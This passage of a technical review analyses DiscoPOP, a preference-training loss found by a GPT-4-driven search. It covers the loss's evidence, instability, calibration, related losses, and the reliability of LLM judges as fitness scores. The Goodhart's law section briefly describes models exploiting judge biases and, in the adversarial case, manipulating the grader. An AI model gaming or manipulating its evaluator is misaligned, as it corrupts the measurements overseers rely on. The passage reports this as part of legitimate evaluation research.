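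The column for the official model is more informative. Hugging Face had released a chat model trained from the same starting point with the DPO loss, and the researchers based their own recipe on code that reproduces it. The two DPO models should therefore be nearly identical, but their scores on the length-controlled comparison with GPT-4 differ by 1.92 points. The official model scores 14.73, about the same as DiscoPOP's 14.78.

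DiscoPOP's clearest win is in the fourth row, where it leads the researchers' own DPO model by 1.84 points, with standard errors of only 0.3. But the two DPO models differ by 3.46 points on that measure. The printed errors reflect the limited number of test instructions but leave out variation between training runs, which the gap between the two DPO models suggests is at least as large as DiscoPOP's lead. Measuring this variation by training five models with each loss would have taken about 40 GPU-hours, a tenth of the training time used in the search.

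On TL;DR, DPO scored higher on three of the four measures and DiscoPOP on one, all by less than a point. Lu and colleagues report this fairly, placing DiscoPOP slightly below the top performers. But the summarization results don't support the reference to state-of-the-art performance in their abstract, or Sakana AI's announcement that the loss was "outperforming Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and other existing methods" across several held-out tasks.

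### Film reviews and the choice of β

The strongest evidence for DiscoPOP comes from a smaller experiment that needed no LLM judge. The researchers took a version of GPT-2, an early, small language model, that had already been fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews, and trained it on preference pairs to write positive reviews. Each test prompt was the first 2 to 8 tokens of a review, and the model wrote up to 60 more. A separate sentiment classifier scored the result, and this score was the reward. The researchers also measured the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model.

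They trained models at nine values of β from 0.01 to 5. Plotting reward against KL divergence over this range largely avoids the problem that Tang and colleagues' results raise for comparisons at a single β. The better loss is the one that gets more reward at the same KL divergence.

At β = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP achieved higher reward and lower divergence than DPO. At 0.5 and 1.0 both losses did worse, though DiscoPOP generally kept the higher reward. Divergence rose at these larger values, although a larger β should keep a model closer to its reference, and the paper does not explain why. The plotted points average ten rounds of text generation, which reduces the effect of chance in sampling reviews but not in training. Still, an advantage at three neighbouring settings is better evidence than a single pair of scores, and it is the paper's strongest evidence that DiscoPOP differs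 usefully from DPO, though it comes from a small model and a narrow task.

### Where training breaks down

DiscoPOP failed at the ends of the β range. At β = 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, although the preference pairs favoured positive ones, and its reward was only about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suspect that the pairs were caught in the trough, and the shape of the loss supports this explanation. The trough and bump stay at fixed values of βρ, so their ρ values move further from zero as β falls. To get over the bump, a pair has to reach ρ = 1.44 at β = 0.05, but 7.2 at β = 0.01. The loss starts by pushing every pair towards the bottom of the trough, which at β = 0.01 is at ρ = −11.9 and corresponds to a clear preference for the rejected review.

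At β = 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and the model then collapsed, producing NaN ("not a number") values. The researchers suggest that the gradient is too large in the non-convex part of the loss and that capping its size (gradient clipping) might help. The formula gives only limited support to this explanation, because DiscoPOP's slope is never steeper than the DPO loss's maximum slope at the same β.

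Another possible cause is numerical overflow. For a very badly ranked pair, the exponential term should approach zero, because its weight shrinks faster than exp(−x) grows. But GPT-4's code computes the weight and exp(−x) separately, then multiplies them. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−x) overflows to infinity once x falls below about −88.7. The weight has by then rounded to zero, and zero times infinity is NaN. At β = 2.5 this happens at ρ = −35.5, which a model could plausibly reach after a spike. At β = 0.05 it would take a ρ of about −1,770. If the repaired code does the same multiplication, clipping the gradient could at best make the problem rarer. No published test has checked this explanation.

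The researchers attribute the failures partly to the search, which kept β at 0.05, so no candidate lost fitness for misbehaving at other values. They also point out that β now controls both the shape of the loss and the pull towards the reference model. They propose that later searches give a loss several constants that can be tuned separately.

### Does the trough catch bad labels?

Lu and colleagues hypothesize that the trough might filter out unreliable preference data. Such data contain mistakes and near-ties, and a model that fits every pair learns some of these errors. The slope is zero at the bottom of the trough, so a pair that settles there stops influencing the policy. This would filter the data if the pairs that settle there are mostly the doubtful ones.

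To check, the researchers looked at where the IMDb training pairs ended up. They found 1.35 per cent of the pairs between the trough and the bump, 6.22 per cent below the trough and 92.43 per cent past the bump. The dataset also includes a sentiment score for each review. As the hypothesis predicts, the two reviews in a pair had closer scores between the trough and the bump, where the average difference was 0.98, against 3.86 for all pairs.

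However, the paper almost certainly swaps the mean differences for the pairs below the trough and those above the bump, which it prints as 4.09 and 1.14. Because 92.43 per cent of pairs lie above the bump, the printed figures would make the average outside the middle region about 1.3, but the paper gives 3.9. Swapping the two means gives 3.9. The pairs below the trough then have an average difference of 1.14, hardly more than the 0.98 of those in the middle.

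That weakens the case considerably. Close pairs are common wherever the policy has failed to rank a pair correctly, including where the loss has the same slope as DPO. The simplest explanation is that close pairs are hard to learn. A model trained with DPO would probably show the same pattern, but the researchers did not run that comparison. The count may also be wrong. The table describes the middle region in terms of βρ, and if the researchers counted that way at β = 0.05, the region was 20 times too wide and the true share of pairs in it is below 1.35 per cent. Even at 1.35 per cent, the pairs are so few that ignoring them is unlikely to change the trained model much.

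### Use and testing since 2024

Lu and colleagues released the search code and scripts for repeating the chat, summarization and IMDb experiments, and they specify the exact PyTorch version needed to rerun them. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for preference training in its TRL library, lists DiscoPOP among 15 available losses. Its default τ is 0.05, but its default β is 0.1, twice the value in the search. With the repaired formula, these settings put the bump at ρ = 0.72 and give a starting slope of +0.078, compared with −0.05 for DPO. The page's claim that DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on AlpacaEval, IMDb and TL;DR is wrong for TL;DR.

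Independent tests of DiscoPOP seem to be rare. Two large comparisons of training methods, from 2025 and 2026, leave it out, though they help in judging how plausible its gains are.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 methods on TL;DR and on a dataset of helpful and harmless replies, using more than 3,500 training runs at Google. They tuned every method equally, trying three values for each of three settings. DPO and IPO, which uses a squared loss, were in the leading group, along with three methods that do not use preference pairs in this way. Their version of DPO collects new preferences during training, so it is stronger than the version DiscoPOP was compared with. The policy had only 2 billion parameters, and the model that judged the win rates was right about 70 per cent of the time. The study suggests that a well-tuned DPO is hard to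 improve on, though it can't rank losses of similar quality.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, varied only the loss, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 20 losses, including DPO, the hinge loss and IPO, with five runs each. The models trained with DPO solved an average of 49.8 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. After correction for the number of comparisons, no other loss was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li estimates that changing the loss typically changes the score by about 1 point, compared with about 50 points for changing the size of the model.

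A loss that was not significantly better than DPO in this comparison may still be better. The best alternative beat DPO by 4.1 points but missed the strict significance threshold, and individual DPO runs typically differed from their average by 2.3 points. A gain of two points, the size reported for DiscoPOP on AlpacaEval, would have been almost impossible to detect. The comparison also ran all 20 losses with fixed settings, on maths problems instead of conversation.

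In Li's results, SimPO was the worst loss at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8 per cent against 83.9 for DPO. If model size can reverse the order of two losses, DiscoPOP's results on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma and the much smaller GPT-2 are a poor guide to how it would do on any other model.

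## Whether the discovered preference losses belong to known families

Lu and colleagues listed seven of GPT-4's losses, including DiscoPOP, as their best and contrasted them with hand-designed convex losses. The natural family to compare them with is the one Tang and colleagues described, in which a loss is some function f applied to βρ. Some of the seven fit this family easily, and others do not fit at all.

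### What the family requires

Lu and colleagues describe the family as allowing any such f. Tang and colleagues also require f to be convex and to have a negative slope at zero for their own analysis.

A curve is convex if a straight line between any two of its points never runs below it. Such a curve has at most one valley, so minimizing the loss along it cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. The condition applies only to f as a function of βρ. Training a neural network is not a convex problem even with the DPO loss, because ρ depends on billions of parameters in a complicated way.

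The slope condition matters most at the start of training, when ρ is close to zero. There, Tang and colleagues approximate the loss by

f(0) + f′(0) · βρ + ½ · f″(0) · (βρ)²

where f′(0) is the slope at zero and f″(0) the curvature. If the slope is negative, the middle term falls as ρ rises, so training favours the chosen answer. If the curvature is positive, the last term is smallest at ρ = 0 and holds the policy near the reference model. DiscoPOP has a slope of about +0.78 and a curvature of about −4.4, so at the start both terms work backwards: one favours the rejected answer and the other pushes the policy away from the reference.

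Besides the four losses discussed earlier, Tang and colleagues' list of convex examples includes the truncated quadratic loss, max(0, 1 − βρ)², and the Savage loss, 1/(1 + exp(βρ))². The Savage loss does not meet their convexity condition. It varies between 0 and 1, and a convex curve that stays between two limits has to be flat. They trained models with it and found that it did about as well as the others. Preference training with a non-convex loss therefore appeared before DiscoPOP, in a paper that Lu and colleagues built on.

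### Calibration, and why the slope at zero matters

The slope condition comes from the theory of classification. Suppose many raters compare two answers, A and B, and a share η of them prefer A. Let α be the gap between the scores that a model gives A and B. The average loss over all the raters is

η · f(α) + (1 − η) · f(−α)

In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) asked when minimizing this average gives α the sign that most raters would want. They call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every η other than one half, the lowest average loss when α is zero or has the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest overall. The exponential loss meets this condition. At η = 0.7, for example, its average reaches a minimum of 0.917 at α = 0.42, but is never below 1 when α is zero or negative.

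*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) states that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when its derivative at zero exists and is negative. The average loss has slope (2η − 1) · f′(0) at α = 0. If most raters prefer A and f′(0) is negative, the average loss falls as α rises above zero, and because the loss is convex, its minimum must be on that side. If f′(0) is positive, the minimum is on the other side. For example, the loss (βρ + 1)² has a positive derivative at zero and its minimum at βρ = −1, so a model trained to convergence on unanimous preferences would favour the answers that everyone rejected. The derivative must also exist because a kink at zero can keep the minimum at α = 0 when the raters are almost evenly split.

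A non-convex loss can have several minima, and its slope at ρ = 0 does not show which is lowest. With η = 0.7 and β = 0.05, DiscoPOP's average loss is 0.847 at ρ = 0. It falls to 0.807 near ρ = −3.3, which has the wrong sign, but its lowest value is 0.649, near ρ = 23. The lowest value is also at a positive ρ for every other η above one half. DiscoPOP is therefore classification-calibrated although its slope at zero is positive, a result calculated here from its formula. Calibration guarantees only that the lowest point has the correct sign. Gradient descent starts at ρ = 0 and at first moves towards the minimum with the wrong sign.

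*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in preference training, minimizing a calibrated loss gives a reward that ranks answers in their true order, and that a policy based on such a reward earns more true reward on average than the reference model. The proof assumes that the data cover every pair of answers and that training finds the best possible solution. The theorem itself poses little difficulty for DiscoPOP, but the trough in DiscoPOP's loss makes it doubtful that training will find that solution.

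### The other six losses

The formulas below follow GPT-4's code before the repair with τ. In them, x is βρ with β = 0.05, and L(x), E(x) and H(x) are the logistic, exponential and hinge losses defined earlier.

- **CELL** (combined exponential and logistic loss): ½ · L(x) + ½ · E(x).
- **AQL** (adaptive quantile loss): q · L(x) + (1 − q) · H(x), where q = σ(β(m − ρ)) and m = 0.5 + 0.01 · (σ(mean ρ) − 0.5).
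- **AQFL** (adaptive quantile feedback loss): r · L(x) + (1 − r) · H(x), where r = σ(0.1 · |ρ − m|). Here m depends on the mean and spread of ρ in the batch.
- **DBAQL** (dynamic blended adaptive quantile loss): v · L(x/0.9) + (1 − v) · E(0.9x), where v = σ(variance of ρ in the batch).
- **PADLL** (performance adaptive decay logistic loss): 0.9 · L(x) if ρ is zero or more, and 0.45 · L(x) if it is negative.
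- **PFL** (policy focused loss): ½ · L(ρ) if the policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, and 2 · H(ρ) otherwise.

The table sorts all seven by the properties discussed so far. For losses that use batch statistics, it treats those statistics as fixed.

| Loss | Depends on ρ alone? | Convex? | Continuous? | Negative slope at zero? | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
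| DiscoPOP | Yes | No | Yes | No | Logistic and exponential, weights vary with ρ |
| CELL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Logistic and exponential, equal weights |
| AQL | Almost | No | Yes | Yes | Logistic and hinge, weights vary with ρ |
| AQFL | No, also the batch | No | Yes | Yes | Logistic and hinge, weights vary with ρ and the batch |
| DBAQL | No, also the batch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Logistic and exponential, weights vary with the batch |
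| PADLL | Yes | No | No, jumps at zero | Yes, on both sides | Logistic, reweighted |
| PFL | No, also the policy's own ranking | No | No, jumps when the ranking flips | Yes, in both cases | Logistic or hinge |

Only CELL meets every condition that Tang and colleagues set. If the family includes every function of βρ, DiscoPOP and PADLL also belong. AQL then belongs for practical purposes, because its m always lies between 0.495 and 0.505, so the batch changes the weight q by less than 0.0001.

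Only CELL's particular blend is new, and near the start of training it is close to DPO with a different β. Tang and colleagues measure how strongly a loss initially keeps the policy near the reference model by multiplying β by the absolute ratio of the loss's curvature to its slope. This ratio is 0.5 for DPO and 0.83 for CELL, so by this measure CELL at β = 0.05 starts out like DPO at β = 0.083. Part of any difference between their scores could therefore come from the effective β rather than the new curve.

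### Losses that depend on the batch or the policy

DBAQL had the highest fitness of the seven, 7.978 against 7.888 for DPO, but it may be almost the same as DPO for much of training. At the start, every ρ is zero, so the variance is zero and the two curves get equal weight. Once the variance reaches 5, the logistic curve gets more than 99 per cent of the weight, which makes DBAQL nearly identical to DPO with a β of 0.056 instead of 0.05. Each GPU processed two pairs at a time. If it computed the variance from those two pairs, as training code of this kind usually does, a difference of 3.2 between their values of ρ is enough to bring the variance to 5.

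Before that point, training can lower the DBAQL loss by spreading out the values of ρ in a batch, whatever the raters preferred. This shifts weight from the loss's exponential part to its logistic part, which is always lower. No function of a single pair's ρ can reproduce this effect, and nothing suggests that it is useful. The code computes the "quantile" in the loss's name but never uses it. On AlpacaEval, DBAQL scored below DPO on all four measures.

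Using batch statistics was not new either. The paired KTO loss, one of the four losses in the first message to GPT-4, also averages over the batch.

PFL depends on the policy's own ranking of the two answers, which ρ does not determine. In the earlier example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, so the policy ranks the pair correctly only once ρ exceeds 2. Until then PFL uses the hinge loss, which is flat from ρ = 1 onwards. Between 1 and 2, the policy still ranks the rejected answer higher, but the gradient is zero. GPT-4's comment in the code says that this part of the loss should "emphasize incorrect predictions", but for this pair it stops doing so before the ranking is correct.

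PFL's code also omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, twenty times the value in the other runs. Its score therefore reflects both the form of the loss and the change in β. On AlpacaEval it had the lowest win rate of the seven against GPT-4, at 8.15 per cent, compared with 11.23 per cent for DPO.

### A jump and a bump

PADLL, the loss that beat DPO in the published search log, doubles from 0.312 to 0.624 as ρ rises from just below zero to zero, so an improvement in the policy there raises the loss. This jump doesn't misdirect training, because training uses only the slope, and the software that computes slopes treats a sudden step as flat. The computed slope is −0.225 per unit of βρ just below zero and −0.45 just above. Both are negative, so training always pushes towards the chosen answer, but half as hard when ρ is negative.

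DiscoPOP's rise around ρ = 0 is gentler than the visible jump in PADLL, but it is smooth, so it affects the slope and reverses the direction of training. PADLL's jump does not change that direction.

DiscoPOP's rise comes from how fast it switches between two curves, as a comparison with AQL shows. Both losses start near the logistic curve for badly ranked pairs and move to a second curve for well-ranked ones, which is the hinge in AQL and the exponential in DiscoPOP. The hinge and the exponential have the same value and slope at zero. But GPT-4 multiplied ρ by β in AQL's weight and not in DiscoPOP's, so DiscoPOP switches between its curves twenty times as fast. AQL's slope at zero is −0.67. With β in its weight, DiscoPOP would have the same slope there to two decimal places, and neither trough nor bump.

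### Earlier non-convex losses

Researchers in classification have long used non-convex losses, mainly to limit the effect of wrong labels. The logistic loss keeps growing as a pair becomes more badly ranked, so a single wrong label can have a lasting effect on training. A bounded loss eventually levels off for such a pair. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(x)), levels off at 1, and the ramp loss is a straight slope between two flat sections. The Savage loss is also bounded, and Tang and colleagues note its robustness to outliers.

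The sigmoid and ramp losses are also symmetric, meaning that f(x) + f(−x) is the same constant K for every x. This gives a precise guarantee. If annotators flip a share ε of the labels at random, the average loss for a pair becomes

(1 − ε) · f(x) + ε · f(−x) = (1 − 2ε) · f(x) + εK

Label errors shrink the loss and add a constant, but they don't move its minimum if fewer than half the labels are wrong. Nishimori and colleagues based their preference training method, SymPO, on this property. They also extended the guarantee to one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who favours answers from one model. Swapping the order of two answers flips the label, so one-sided errors affect the average loss in the same way as random flips at some overall rate. If the first-listed answer is better in 80 per cent of pairs and annotators mislabel half of the rest, that rate is 10 per cent.

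*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) proves that a symmetric loss is calibrated exactly when it can go lower at positive x than at zero or negative x. Like the result for DiscoPOP, this condition depends on the lowest point of the curve, wherever that is, and not on the slope at zero. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) reports that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers that have to withstand small, deliberate changes to their inputs, so it considers non-convex losses such as the ramp and sigmoid instead.

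None of these earlier losses has DiscoPOP's bump. The sigmoid, ramp and Savage losses never rise as βρ increases. The squared loss used in IPO rises beyond βρ = 1, but it has only one minimum. This comparison covers only the best-known examples, so we cannot rule out an obscure precedent.

DiscoPOP also lacks the features that make the other non-convex losses robust. It has no upper limit, and for badly ranked pairs it is the logistic loss. It is also not symmetric, because f(x) + f(−x) is not constant. The sum is 1.69 at x = 0, 1.58 at 0.48 and 3.10 at 3. The theory of robust losses therefore does not support Lu and colleagues' suggestion that the trough filters out bad labels, although the trough could do so by some other mechanism.

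### Searching a family with built-in limits

In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) searched for preference losses without using a language model. They defined a family of objectives by formula, then used an algorithm to adjust the numbers in it.

Their family generalizes DPO in two places. The derivation of DPO penalizes distance from the reference model with the KL divergence, and this is why ρ contains logarithms. Alfano and colleagues allow other measures of distance, each generated by a function called a mirror map. Repeating the derivation then replaces the logarithm with another increasing function, u, and the policy should maximize

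g( β · [ u(π(y_w)) − u(π_ref(y_w)) − u(π(y_l)) + u(π_ref(y_l)) ] )

The outer function g must also be increasing. Setting u to the logarithm and g to log σ gives DPO. A second version drops the reference model and adds a separate reward for giving the chosen answer a high probability.

The researchers represented each unknown function by a small neural network with 126 hidden units. Its weights could not be negative and each unit computed an increasing function, so the whole network was also increasing. They improved the weights with an evolution strategy. At each step, they drew 128 random changes to the weights and both added and subtracted each one, which gave 256 slightly different objectives. They trained an agent with each objective, measured its reward over 100 episodes, and moved the weights in the direction that tended to raise the reward.

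Since g always increases, the corresponding loss always falls, so the search could never have found DiscoPOP's bump or the squared loss, which is an established method with a good theoretical motivation. But this limit also means that every candidate pushes each pair in the right direction. A falling loss has f(x) below f(−x) for every positive x, so a gap on the majority's side always has a lower average loss than the same gap on the other side. DiscoPOP breaks this rule for ρ up to about 4 at β = 0.05.

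The family is also wider than f(βρ) because, if u is not the logarithm, the objective can depend on the four probabilities in ways that ρ does not capture. It allows non-convex losses too, as long as they keep decreasing. It does not include batch statistics or a switch like the one in PFL unless someone adds them to the formula.

Alfano and colleagues ran the search on a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to walk without using one of its legs. The data consisted of 1,280 pairs of recorded runs, and the simulator's reward measured success directly. An agent trained specifically for this task scored about 3,900. The table gives average scores over 25 trained agents, with standard errors. The researchers evolved the objective in the last row on data with 30 per cent of the labels flipped.

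| Objective | Clean labels | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 ± 58 | 3,082 ± 80 | 1,519 ± 140 |
| IPO | 3,618 ± 44 | 3,162 ± 66 | 1,133 ± 115 |
| Imitating the chosen runs only | 3,287 ± 62 | 2,733 ± 45 | 2,049 ± 33 |
| Evolved objective | 3,931 ± 69 | 3,834 ± 82 | 3,417 ± 82 |

The gains are far larger than the errors, which was not the case in the chat experiments with DiscoPOP. The gains came mostly from changing g. When the researchers fixed g at log σ and kept the reference model, the search rediscovered DPO, which suggests the logarithm is hard to improve on.

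The objective evolved on noisy labels gives smaller updates to pairs that the agent ranks wrongly than to pairs it already ranks correctly, whereas DPO does the opposite. Like the evolved objective, PADLL gives less weight to some pairs, though more crudely, by halving the weight of those with a negative ρ. Robust losses ignore badly ranked pairs. These three approaches were developed in quite different ways, but all reflect the idea that a pair the model strongly disagrees with may have the wrong label.

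The evolved curves for g did poorly when Alfano and colleagues used them to train language models. They suspect the curves had overfitted to the robot task, where the data cover the possible behaviour much better than any set of chat answers could. A more general lesson did transfer, which was to keep training on pairs the model already ranks correctly. They used this lesson to design by hand an objective that shifts gradually from imitating the chosen answers to comparing pairs. With Gemma 7B and the preference data from the DiscoPOP search, the best version of this objective had an AlpacaEval win rate of 35.4 per cent, against 30.7 for DPO. After correction for length, DPO led by 31.0 to 29.1.

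Alfano and colleagues regard the two kinds of search as complementary, since one could combine a loss written by a language model with a learned mirror map. A loss written as code can include a batch statistic, a jump or a reversed slope that a fixed family excludes. The 2024 search produced losses with all of these features, few of which look deliberate.

### Is a mixture of known losses new?

The argument against novelty is that GPT-4 recombined standard parts in ways any specialist could have tried. All seven objectives use the logistic loss, alone or with the hinge or exponential loss. Tang and colleagues had listed all three and had trained language models with the exponential loss. CELL averages two of the listed losses, PADLL is DPO with two weights, and DBAQL becomes DPO as the variance grows.

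That argument works for CELL but not for DiscoPOP. The exponential curve lies above the logistic one everywhere, so any curve between them is a mixture of the two with some weight that varies with x. Calling a loss a mixture therefore tells us little about it unless the weights are fixed. With fixed weights, a mixture of two falling curves always falls, as CELL does. DiscoPOP rises around ρ = 0, even though the logistic and exponential curves both fall everywhere. If a loss counts as new when it trains a model differently from any known loss, DiscoPOP is more clearly new than the other six.

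DiscoPOP's distinctive behaviour comes from the missing β, which was probably an oversight. An accidental origin would not count against the loss if it worked better, but the results do not show that the bump helps. PADLL has no bump in the gradients used in training, and it scored higher than DiscoPOP on six of the eight AlpacaEval and summarization measures, mostly by small margins. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP over PADLL partly for its "unconventional properties".

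## Language-model judges as the fitness score

DBAQL had the highest fitness in the 2024 search but scored below DPO on every AlpacaEval measure. DiscoPOP and PADLL had lower fitness but did better on AlpacaEval. This mismatch has a lot to do with how Lu and colleagues measured fitness. They had an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, score each trained model's replies to a fixed set of questions.

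### MT-Bench as a stand-in for human readers

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote the 80 MT-Bench questions for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). There are ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, role play, maths and coding, and every question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which each sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 replies out of 10.

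A travel post has no single right answer for a program to check, and human readers are slow and expensive. A search with 100 candidates would have required people to read 16,000 replies. GPT-4 can replace human readers only to the extent that it agrees with them. Zheng and colleagues tested this agreement with 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared answers from six models. On first replies, excluding ties, GPT-4's grades matched a person's choice 85 per cent of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. With ties included, agreement was 60 per cent between GPT-4 and a person and 63 per cent between two people.

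The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no chatbot training, to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. For models of similar quality, agreement fell to about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A search for objectives almost always compares similar models, because it trains the same Gemma 7B on the same data with each candidate objective.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measured how finely MT-Bench can distinguish models. Among 20 leading chat models, it counted the pairs whose 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6 per cent of the pairs, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 separated 83.2 per cent. AlpacaEval has ten times as many prompts, and its judge compares two answers instead of grading each alone. Both benchmarks ranked the 20 models in roughly the same order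 as human voters did, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.92. MT-Bench is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two models people will prefer when the models are far apart in the ranking, but a poor one when they are close together.

### Goodhart's law

A search that picks the candidate with the best grade turns the grade into a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, repeat the usual warning that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The warning is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point in 1975 about statistical regularities that people try to use for control.

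Noise in the judge's scores can cause this on its own. The winner of a search usually owes its score partly to quality and partly to luck, so its next score will tend to be lower. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart and compares it to picking basketball players by height alone.

A search can also exploit a judge's biases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a grading model may learn to reward length itself, and selecting for high grades then produces answers that are longer but no better. In the adversarial version of this problem, the trained model actively manipulates the grader.

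Noise and bias call for different remedies, since more measurements reduce noise but not bias. They may also differ in how much harm they do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal when large errors in the measure are rare enough, but can be harmful when they are common. An average of 160 grades, each limited to ten points, is rarely far off by chance, so selecting on that noise should waste effort without making the chosen loss worse than a random pick. Bias could do more damage if the judge consistently overrates a certain style of answer.

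### Fitness against AlpacaEval

The table lists the seven losses in order of fitness, with DPO for comparison. The AlpacaEval columns give win rates in per cent, and the last row gives each column's rank correlation with fitness across the seven losses.

| Loss | MT-Bench | Against GPT-4 | Same, length-controlled | Against starting model | Same, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 | 12.81 | 78.72 | 63.34 |
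| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 | 11.41 | 72.06 | 54.40 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.11 | 13.63 | 76.34 | 60.94 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 | 14.89 | 81.10 | 64.14 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63 | 15.55 | 79.32 | 64.41 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27 | 12.26 | 71.75 | 57.48 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 | 14.78 | 79.27 | 65.18 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15 | 10.67 | 68.27 | 56.14 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.32 | −0.25 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the win rate against GPT-4, the squared differences between the two ranks of each loss add up to 38, so the correlation is 1 − 6 · 38 / (7 · 48), or 0.32. About one in four random orderings would have a correlation at least this high.

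This comparison is a little unfair to MT-Bench because the seven losses had already been selected for high fitness, and a measure looks less informative when only its top scorers remain. But adding the four baselines (DPO, Hugging Face's official DPO model, the hinge loss and paired KTO) widens the range of scores, and the correlation with the win rate against GPT-4 still drops to 0.05. Paired KTO had by far the lowest fitness of the eleven, at 7.603, yet it won 12.57 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4, more than DPO did.

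### How much luck could explain

DBAQL beat DPO by 0.090 on MT-Bench. The two DPO models, which should be nearly identical, differed by 0.078. The scores of the seven losses also span 0.078, from 7.900 to 7.978. PADLL's published fitness is the figure from the search log, so it seems nobody retrained and regraded the winners before listing them.

Three published scores give an idea of the noise, because they all come from DPO or a practically identical loss. The researchers' own DPO model scored 7.888, the official one scored 7.810, and the first candidate in the log, whose margin was too small to matter, scored 7.709. Their mean is 7.80 and their standard deviation is 0.09. If 100 losses were all exactly as good as DPO, and their scores were normally distributed with this mean and standard deviation, the best score would on average be 2.5 standard deviations, or about 0.22, above the mean.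 That would be 8.03, which is higher than DBAQL's 7.978.

This estimate is very rough because it uses only three scores. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimated value, so the gain from luck could be as small as 0.12 or larger than 1. Hugging Face trained the official model separately, and some of its difference may not be due to chance.

The hundred candidates were not equally good. Excluding the loss with the missing minus sign, the 13 trained candidates in the published log averaged 7.70, with a standard deviation of 0.18. That is twice the standard deviation of the DPO scores, so MT-Bench probably did detect some poor losses. But even if only 20 of the hundred were as good as DPO and the rest had no chance of winning, luck would still raise the best score among those 20 by about 0.17, to 7.97, which is almost exactly DBAQL's score. The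 fitness scores are therefore about what we would expect if the search had found nothing better than DPO, though they don't rule out a small real improvement.

### Choosing DiscoPOP by other tests

DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven on fitness and was chosen partly for its results on AlpacaEval, summarization and film reviews, so those tasks no longer count as held out for it. Choosing a loss by these results is a milder form of the same problem, because the best of seven equally good losses would beat the average by 1.35 standard deviations by chance, compared with 2.5 for the best of a hundred.

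Lu and colleagues justify choosing DiscoPOP by its consistently high performance across tasks. This is a good argument against pure luck, because a lucky result on one task should not carry over to models trained separately for another. Results for the seven losses give this argument some support. Their win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and against human-chosen summaries have a rank correlation of 0.68, whereas fitness has a correlation of exactly 0 with the summarization results. Seven losses are too few to establish either correlation firmly, but the results suggest that the losses do differ in quality and that MT-Bench was a poor way to find the better ones.

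Consistent results across tasks are weaker evidence against judge bias here because GPT-4 models judged both the chat answers and the summaries. A bias toward a certain style could favour the same loss on both. Only the film-review task did not use an LLM judge.

### What judges get wrong

Zheng and colleagues reported several biases in language-model judges in 2023. They took 23 answers containing a list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9 per cent of the time. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate 10 per cent higher than human raters did, although there was too little data to determine whether this was self-preference.

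"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" also shows that a model's MT-Bench score can rise without the model becoming much more knowledgeable. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations raised its score from 2.74 to 5.95, and training on a far larger set raised it to 6.00. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the small set raised the score only from 35.2 to 37.3, while the large one raised it to 47.1. The small set had mostly taught the model a style that the GPT-4 judge scored highly and that people probably liked too.

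In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges released in 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers that deserved a tie. The scores below range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

| Judge | Prefers formatted text to plain prose | Prefers the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
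| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting mattered most. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators preferred the version with headings and bullet points 57 per cent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it between 73 and 97 per cent of the time. The judges differed on length, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges recognized this at least 88 per cent of the time.

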